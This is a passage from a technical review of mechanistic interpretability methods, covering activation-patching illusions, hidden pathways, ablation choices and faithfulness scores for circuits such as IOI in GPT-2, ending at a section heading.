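Some unnatural states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, there may be directions v for which Wv = 0. Moving the activation along such a direction doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if a later layer uses only the sign of a number, replacing 3 with an unusual value such as 0.5 has no effect.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention. In their example, a small network assigns an input to class A when the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Each class has two inputs, and they apply mean-difference patching to both class B inputs to turn them into class A.

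| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed. The first works through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs, while the second works through unit 1, which the network also uses on a real A input. A researcher who checked only the network's answers would count both as evidence of how it recognises class A.

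A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network classified the patched input as A until a separate signal rose above 0.75, and then as a third class. Without the patch, the signal would have had to rise above 1 to cause that switch. Testing the patch only where the signal was weak would have missed this difference.

Whether a divergence matters depends on what researchers claim. A hidden pathway is a serious objection to the claim that the model itself uses a direction, but it doesn't count against the narrower claim that changing that direction can control the output.

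### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how DAS can return a direction that the model does not use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the number to the output.

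The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units equally. We patch along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They extend 5/√2 and 1/√2 along v.
2. The difference is 4/√2. Multiplying it by v gives a change of (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives a new state of (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch made the network behave as if its input were 5, just as patching h₃ would. It worked because the disconnected unit differed between the two runs, and the patch moved part of that difference into the dormant unit, h₂. Copying both units in full would have changed nothing, because h₂ is 0 in both runs.

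Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the IOI task. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, first in the MLP of layer 8 and then in the residual stream just after it. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. The table shows how much of the original logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect of the patch.

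| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Without the disconnected part, the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found effective directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction need not reflect anything the layer has learned. They expect the illusion to be common, because any MLP between two components that communicate is likely to contain both a disconnected direction that varies with the input and a dormant one that could affect the output. They advise running DAS on the residual stream,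 which all the information at a token position must pass through, and checking the result in other ways.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that removing the disconnected part also makes the genuine direction in the toy network look illusory. The output doesn't depend on some combinations of h₂ and h₃, and the direction for h₃ partly overlaps with them. Without that overlap, the patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the original effect. Wu and colleagues see the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations.

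Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They had also reported the illusion in a second task, recalling facts, but there they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only have learned to return one particular answer.

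The objection to the test is correct, so a direction that fails it may still be genuine. The case against the MLP direction is stronger because the results from the whole-layer patch and the random weights support the same conclusion. The two groups also agree on the main measurements. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups could not settle how often successful patches use a hidden pathway, because nobody knew the true mechanism in enough cases to estimate it.

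### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with a known answer by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. Each pathway unit measures the activation along some direction and stays at zero unless the result exceeds the highest value on any of the test prompts. If the highest value were 4.0, for example, the unit might start to respond at 4.2, and a patch that raised the value to 5.0 would give the unit an activation of 0.8. On the unpatched prompts, the pathway units stay at zero and the models give the same answers as before.

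They used two tasks. In one, the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys near the cabinet are". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including full patches of the residual stream, mean-difference patches of various strengths and several versions of DAS. For models with planted pathways, they compared each intervention's result with the pathways on and off. If an intervention gave the intended answer only with the pathways on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

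The pathways came in four kinds. The first used new units, the second pushed one existing neuron outside its normal range, and the third did the same to 64. In all three, at least one unit behaved in a way it never does on natural inputs. The fourth changed 128 neurons but kept each within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen then tested ways of detecting wrong-mechanism successes without knowing where the pathways were. One approach measures the patched activation's distance from either the nearest natural activation or a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations (local PCA). Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, instead reruns the patched model with each MLP neuron in later layers kept within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the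 neurons jointly towards combinations seen in natural runs.

The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Method | Pathway visible in single units | All neurons within normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
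| Later neurons held within range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Later neurons moved towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, the distance measures scored worse than guessing in every model, from 0.21 to 0.46. The interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that changing the decision often takes a larger change through the genuine mechanism than through a planted pathway. Their test did well on the first three kinds of pathway, but they treat those scores as an upper bound because these pathways have the property the test was designed to detect. On the fourth kind, both versions of the test were unreliable.

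These results cast doubt on the common practice of checking whether patched activations are close to natural ones. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were almost the same size. The changes were similar at different token positions, but only one position affected the model's answers. This is good evidence that the interventions did not simply disrupt the model, but it does not rule out a hidden pathway at that position. The software library described in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) flags a patch as pernicious if it is far from natural activations and has a large effect. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how natural activations vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's tests, this distance alone scored from 0.28 to 0.82.

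DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with pathways visible in single units, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task depended mostly on those pathways. The share fell to 6–25% when each neuron stayed within its range. On verb agreement, it was under 8% in GPT-2 and 47–76% in Qwen for the visible pathways. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the model's own mechanism if an easier hidden pathway is available.

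### What happens in unmodified models

The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in an unaltered model. Liu and Chen therefore repeated the interventions on the original models, adding IOI as a third task. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if holding later neurons within their normal ranges reduced the preference for the answer by more than the size of a typical natural preference.

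Standard methods rarely produced suspicious successes. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any combination of method and task. On IOI in GPT-2, the highest share was 0.3%, for DAS. None of the standard methods produced a meaningful share in Qwen either, and full patches produced no suspicious successes in any model.

They also tried a restricted version of DAS that was not allowed to use the directions where the main signal normally lies. A hidden pathway could explain any success under this restriction. When they excluded only the strongest component of the activations and the direction found by ordinary DAS, the restricted version succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes was suspicious. More likely, the genuine signal extends into the remaining directions. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that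 surprising directions can reflect real structure.

Qwen was the exception. On verb agreement, 49 of 154 restricted successes were suspicious, and 47 of 155 were when the researchers excluded four components instead of one. On the gender task, 12–14% were suspicious. All these cases occurred at the last token, where full patches produced none. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because they cannot confirm that the model never uses these mechanisms, and because later layers may have compensated for the test.

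The low figures elsewhere also have limits. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single units, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The criterion also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it could miss a pathway through attention or at an earlier token. The interventions replaced parts of the residual stream, so the results are only indirect evidence about experiments that ablate individual heads, like those behind the IOI circuit.

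### When a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

Even without a hidden pathway, a patch combines a component from one run with the rest of the model from another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much this combination matters. They define an interaction effect, which for a single component is

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

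In the earlier patching example with invented numbers, denoising a name mover head raised the logit difference by 1.5 and noising it lowered the difference by 0.6. The interaction is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the head matters less when the rest of the model is working normally.

The gaps are much larger in real heads. In GPT-2 small, the name mover L9H9 raised the logit difference by 2.58 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched it into a run with unrelated names. Replacing it in the normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29, as we would expect from self-repair. It therefore ranked first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. The nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to use.

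The interaction depends on how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves everything else, and how far later layers depart from simple addition. For verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.509 for IOI with unrelated names, and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Using more similar prompts reduces the problem but can hide components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped only the two names, the correlation was 0.919, but noising ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26.

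Groups of heads also interact. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated, pushing the model towards the wrong name. Their effect in the ablated model is therefore a poor guide to what they normally do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring interactions instead of trying to eliminate them, because a large interaction is a sign that a component's measured importance depends on the prompts and on the other components.

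### Ways to keep interventions closer to natural states

Resampling replaces a component's value with one from another prompt, so the value is natural but can carry misleading information from that prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of information about the current prompt, from spoofing, the insertion of false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's value with the constant that harms the model's performance least on average across the task's prompts.

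Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimises loss. For the median component in IOI, it caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The constant holds no information about the prompt, so all four methods delete the same information, and Li and Janson conclude that the extra loss under the other three comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation may still put the model in an unnatural state, because the constant doesn't have to be a value that the component ever produces. Liu and Chen's results are also a reason for caution about any intervention that researchers optimise for its effect on the output.

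Another approach, from Grant and colleagues, adds a penalty to DAS when patched activations differ from the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions trained with a version of this penalty also worked better on new classes. But the penalty applies to harmless and pernicious divergence alike.

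Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2 on the gender task, when the planted pathways were visible in single units, the share of DAS successes that depended mostly on those pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so it could usually find the genuine mechanism when the penalty discouraged the shortcut. The penalty worked much less well for restricted DAS, which cannot use the main signal. Restricted DAS succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

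Researchers can also correct an activation after changing it. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on one billion activations. They add noise to the edited activation and use the diffusion model to remove it, which makes the activation more like natural ones. When they used edits to steer a model's writing, this correction made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect. They did not test the correction on claims about circuits. Liu and Chen's distance measures show that a natural-looking activation is not enough for those claims.

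The correction can also produce another unnatural state. In Grant and colleagues' small network, moving the first patched B input to the nearest mixture of natural A activations switches off the hidden unit. The network then no longer classifies the input as A, even though the mixture is the average of the two A activations. No input produces that average either.

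## What a faithfulness score measures

A faithfulness score is often the main evidence that a circuit can account for a behaviour. Calculating the score for a small circuit requires ablating most of the model at once. The score therefore depends on the circuit, the values that replace the ablated activations, and how researchers compare the circuit's output with the model's.

### The common formulas

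The most common score is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, m(C) that of the circuit, and m(∅) that of a fully ablated model. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.6 and the ablated model 1.0. Subtracting the ablated model's score as a baseline gives a faithfulness of (2.6 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 80%. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for the IOI circuit, and their method would give 2.6 / 3.0 = 87%. This difference can determine whether a circuit counts as faithful. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), for example, follows earlier work in calling a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85%, which falls between the two scores.

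The main alternative is the KL divergence from the full model, which compares the probabilities of all tokens:

KL = Σ p(M) × ln(p(M) / p(C)),

where p(M) and p(C) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to a token. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 70%, "John" 2% and everything else 28%, while the circuit gives them 35%, 1% and 64%. "Mary" is 35 times as probable as "John" in both cases, so the logit differences are equal and the first formula gives 100%. If we count everything else as one token, the KL divergence is

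0.70 × ln(2) + 0.02 × ln(2) + 0.28 × ln(0.28 / 0.64) ≈ 0.27.

The circuit reproduces the model's choice between the two names, but not its strong tendency to predict either name rather than another token. This failure shows up in the KL divergence but not in the logit difference.

Some researchers also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls this a test of completeness. A perfect circuit scores 0 because ablating it removes all of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used "completeness" for a different test.

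### One circuit, several scores

An invented example shows how the choice of ablation can change a score. A circuit always adds 1 to the logit difference. One of its heads adds another 2, but only when a component outside the circuit sends it a signal of at least 0.5. The signal is 1 on every task prompt, so the full model's logit difference is 3. On the reference prompts, which supply the replacement values, the signal is 1 half the time and 0 half the time. Ablating everything gives a logit difference of 0.

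| Test | Signal the head receives | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | Always 0.5 | 3 | 100% |
| Resampling | 1 or 0, equally often | 3 or 1, so 2 on average | 67% |

Resampling reveals the head's dependence on the outside component, but mean ablation hides it because the average signal is just strong enough to keep the head working. Both results are valid, but they would give readers different impressions of the circuit if reported separately.

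In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found differences of this size in real circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. They tested the published circuit and three found by algorithms. The algorithms included EAP-IG, a more accurate form of edge attribution patching, and Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
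|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Under resampling, the Edge Pruning circuits match the model's average almost perfectly. Under mean ablation, the same circuits overshoot it by nearly half.

### Scores above 100%

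A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out components that lower the logit difference. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, so the full model scores 3. A circuit made only of the helpful heads scores 5, or 167%.

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" could be the thing signed or the subject of the next clause. In the small model Pythia-70m, they found a circuit of 65 features that affect which reading the model prefers. Its faithfulness was an extreme 3.48, or 348%, while a circuit for a related kind of sentence scored only 0.20.

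Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit lacks many features that favour the opposite reading. When they included features with smaller effects, the score moved towards 1, though unevenly. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand, so they do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. But changing the features they had labelled reversed the model's preferred reading, while changing random features did not, so a circuit with a poor faithfulness score can still contain features that matter.

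The order of averaging can also inflate a score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 on the first and 1.0 on the second. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.0 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while Hanna and Mueller averaged the ratios, which may partly explain their high score. When Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit both ways, averaging the ratios gave much higher scores. On a few prompts, the ratio reached tens of thousands of percent.

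### How the ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues' six decisions are how finely to divide the model, whether to intervene on whole components or single edges, which replacement value to use, which token positions to intervene on, whether to remove the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They varied several of these for IOI, along with some details of the data.

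| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampling instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore the token positions at which the circuit's parts work | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts in mean ablation | Higher |
| Put the repeated name first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Higher |

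Wang and colleagues originally ablated whole heads at specified positions and got a faithfulness score of 87%. But they had described their circuit as a set of edges, so Miller and colleagues argue that ablating edges at those positions is the best test of the hypothesis. The median score on that test was well over 100%. Scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points.

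Miller and colleagues then used a model with a known mechanism to explain why such differences matter. Tracr, a tool that compiles simple programs into transformer weights, had produced a tiny model that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in this model carries only the position of each token. Position is the same on every prompt, so resampling replaces it with an identical value and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes this information, and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

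Earlier researchers had tested three discovery algorithms on this model and concluded that none fully recovered the circuit. The algorithms used resample ablation, but the reference circuit included edges that are needed only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and ran all three algorithms on edges, the algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

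They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit is tested on. In IOI, mean ablation over sentences from the same template preserves whatever leads the model to expect a name. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between two names when the rest of the model already provides that expectation. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to make the model predict a name.

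Researchers can at least check whether a conclusion holds when the method changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation for this reason. Tests also differ in strictness. Gao and colleagues tried part of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. Their early results suggested that this test was much harder to satisfy than the mean ablation they used for their weight-sparse models.

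### High scores that miss the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes on IOI, so its mistakes have little effect on an average score. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether circuits choose the same name as the model separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit gave the correct name. The three circuits found by algorithms reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors, although the training or search that produced them aimed to match the model's full output.

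Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would restore the missing errors, and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the published circuit. The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of them, up from 14.2% for the published circuit, while its agreement with the model on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding a similar number of random combinations did worse, as did shifting the scores towards the wrong name. The published circuit is therefore a good account of how the model succeeds, but it omits heads that help explain the model's errors, which its faithfulness score of 0.956 does not show.

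### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and discovery algorithms use it to guide their search. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. They compared only circuits of the same size, because larger circuits usually preserve more of the behaviour.

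1. Score both circuits on 100 validation prompts by their KL divergence from the full model, using resampling, mean or zero ablation.
2. Run both on 100 other prompts under resampling, and measure how often each gives the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes. This is the held-out agreement.
3. Count the pair as misranked if the circuit with the better KL score has the lower held-out agreement.

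For greater-than, the task of completing a war's end date, step 2 instead measures how often the circuit gives a later year.

In an experiment that involved no discovery algorithm, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models and replaced some of their components with others, from a single one up to 75%. Under resampling, KL misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. Greater-than had the lowest rate, but it rose to 53.4% when the validation score used zero ablation, which is no better than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better validation score did worse on the held-out test by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

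They then compared circuits that four discovery methods found for the same tasks. Edge-SP, like Edge Pruning, learns which edges to keep. Each cell gives the share of pairs that KL misranked, followed by the average loss in held-out agreement among those pairs.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (edge attribution patching) | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
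| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses matter as much as the rates. Each held-out prompt had three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is about three answers out of 300. Many of the misranked pairs under resampling were therefore nearly tied, and a different sample of prompts might have reversed some of them. The losses under zero ablation were larger and are harder to attribute to the choice of prompts.

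Some disagreement is also expected because KL and held-out agreement measure different things. A small change in probabilities can alter the answer when two options are close, and a large change may leave it the same. But the choice of KL is not the main problem, because the other metrics misranked pairs almost as often. Across the four methods under resampling, the misranking rate was 18.0% for KL, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probabilities.

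Geng and colleagues suggest that ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit works. The remaining components receive replacement signals from outside the circuit, and these may disrupt one circuit less than another. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They then restored some of the outside signals to their natural values and checked whether this reversed KL's ranking. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and accepted a set only if it also reversed the ranking on the held-out prompts.

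This reversed 96 of the 100 errors. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically 17 individual connections, was enough. With so many attempts, chance could account for some of the reversals, and the 100 pairs are not a random sample. The result still supports the view that replacement signals can determine which circuit looks better. Of the 50 errors that arose under resampling, 49 were reversible, so taking replacement values from real prompts does not prevent the problem.

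The held-out agreement is a resampling test, so it is not an independent measure of which circuit is right. It may also favour validation scores that use resampling over those that use mean or zero ablation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using its mechanism. Their experiments show that faithfulness scores often disagree with a reasonable test of behaviour, but do not measure how often choosing a circuit by these scores gives the wrong mechanism.

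### Testing a circuit against random ones

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of question into five statistical tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers reject only if the data would be very unlikely under it.

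| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse | Cannot reject it |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's | Cannot reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge of the circuit matters more than removing most irrelevant edges | Cannot reject it for any edge |
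| Sufficiency | The chance that the circuit is more faithful than a random one is below 90% | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | The chance that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one is at most 90% | Reject it |

To test sufficiency and partial necessity, Shi and colleagues compared each published circuit with 100 random circuits, which they built by joining random paths from the model's input to its output until each had enough edges. At the usual 5% significance level, a published circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. If its true chance of beating each one were exactly 90%, it would beat 96 or more about 2% of the time and 95 or more about 6% of the time. To test minimality, they added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the edges this had added, to measure how much removing an irrelevant edge typically matters.

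Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed the tests for equivalence, independence and minimality. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

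A good circuit can fail the equivalence test, because the test counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the model and ignores the size of the difference. For example, a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails. Passing can also be weak evidence, because a null hypothesis is hard to reject with a small or noisy sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

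The comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size probably lacks at least one edge that the task needs. It is much easier for a circuit to beat random circuits of its own size. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did better than each of 100 random edge sets of the same size, so this test does little to distinguish good circuits from mediocre ones.

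Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random edges outside that circuit. But when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This agrees with the earlier finding that ablating IOI's 26 heads lowers the logit difference more than ablating all 144 heads. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

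### Models built with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so researchers also test their methods on models they have built to contain a known circuit. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such models, all small transformers. Their training swaps activations between prompts and requires the output to change as it would in a given program. It also discourages components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. On these models, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than an older method that learns which components to keep, and about as well as EAP-IG.

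Unlike a faithfulness score, such a benchmark can show that a method misses or invents a mechanism. *InterpBench* argues that methods that fail on these models will not give faithful results on the most advanced ones. Success is less informative because the training assigns each step to particular components and keeps the others from interfering, whereas an ordinary model may spread a step over many components, reuse them for other tasks and compensate when one is missing. Geng and colleagues found that KL misranked 8.7% of pairs in ten InterpBench models under resampling, compared with 18.0% in pretrained models. The tasks and the pools of circuits also differed, so how the models were built may explain only part of the gap.

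Even when the mechanism is known, more than one set of edges can count as the correct answer. The diagram of one InterpBench circuit has 30 edges. To reproduce the circuit's behaviour in their edge-based test, Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing connection of the components in the diagram, which gave 587 edges. A method that returned only the 30 edges would match the diagram but might fail the test.

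### Current benchmark results

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, mainly uses ordinary models whose circuits are unknown. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, and MIB plots their faithfulness against size. One score, CPR, is the area under this curve, so it rewards circuits that outperform the model. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so the best score is 0 and circuits that do better or worse than the model are penalised.

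*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on prompts hidden from competitors. For IOI in GPT-2, the CMD was 0.75 for a random ranking of edges, 0.03 for edge attribution patching and 0.02 for the best new entry. That entry kept only edges whose effect had a consistent sign when its designers resampled the training data. It did worse than edge attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09, though this test has only 50 prompts.

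MIB also includes an InterpBench test, which gives some direct evidence about whether success on built models carries over to models like GPT-2. A version of edge attribution patching that uses mean activations recovered the known circuit slightly better than one that uses corrupted prompts, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. On IOI in GPT-2, the mean version did far worse, with a CMD of 0.29 against 0.03 (lower is better). The two tests measure different things, but choosing between the versions by their InterpBench scores would have meant using the worse one for IOI in GPT-2.

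The highest CPR that Arad and colleagues report is 3.20, for a version of EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2. The same method's CMD was 0.04. The method must have selected different edges for each score, because a curve that averages 3.20 cannot stay close enough to 1 for a CMD of 0.04. Its top CPR is therefore little evidence about the circuits behind its CMD.

Newer methods show the same conflict between the scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that learns importance scores for components and tested it on MIB's 12 combinations of task and model. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared it with JuntaLearner, which patches sets of components together to account for interactions such as self-repair. JuntaLearner had the better CMD on MIB's public test prompts. The Matryoshka method had the better CPR, but most of its lead came from circuits that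 outperformed the full model.

Both MIB scores also give little weight to small circuits. The step from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as the step from 50% to 51%, although nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by 50%. A method whose circuits did nothing below 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly above that would have a CMD of about 0.02, as good as the best entry for IOI in GPT-2. The greater-than circuit that ACDC found has about 0.2% of GPT-2's edges, so a method could have an excellent CMD and still fail completely at that size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a summary score that gives more weight to small circuits. They also measure how much removing a circuit harms its own task and subtract the average harm to other tasks, because a faithful circuit can still consist largely of components that the model uses for everything.

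## Whether one behaviour has one circuit

The usual tests do not establish that GPT-2 small has only one IOI circuit, although researchers often refer to "the" IOI circuit. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers generally keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Ranking the edges differently might produce a different set that reaches the same target.

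Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the field's criteria. If two incompatible explanations both satisfy them, the criteria give no reason to prefer either.

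### Two ways to search for an explanation

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. In a circuit-first search, researchers look for a subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. In an algorithm-first search, researchers propose an algorithm and then look for activations that behave like its variables, as users of DAS do.

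A circuit-first search may find several circuits, or one circuit with several possible interpretations. An algorithm-first search may find several algorithms that fit, or the same algorithm in several places.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

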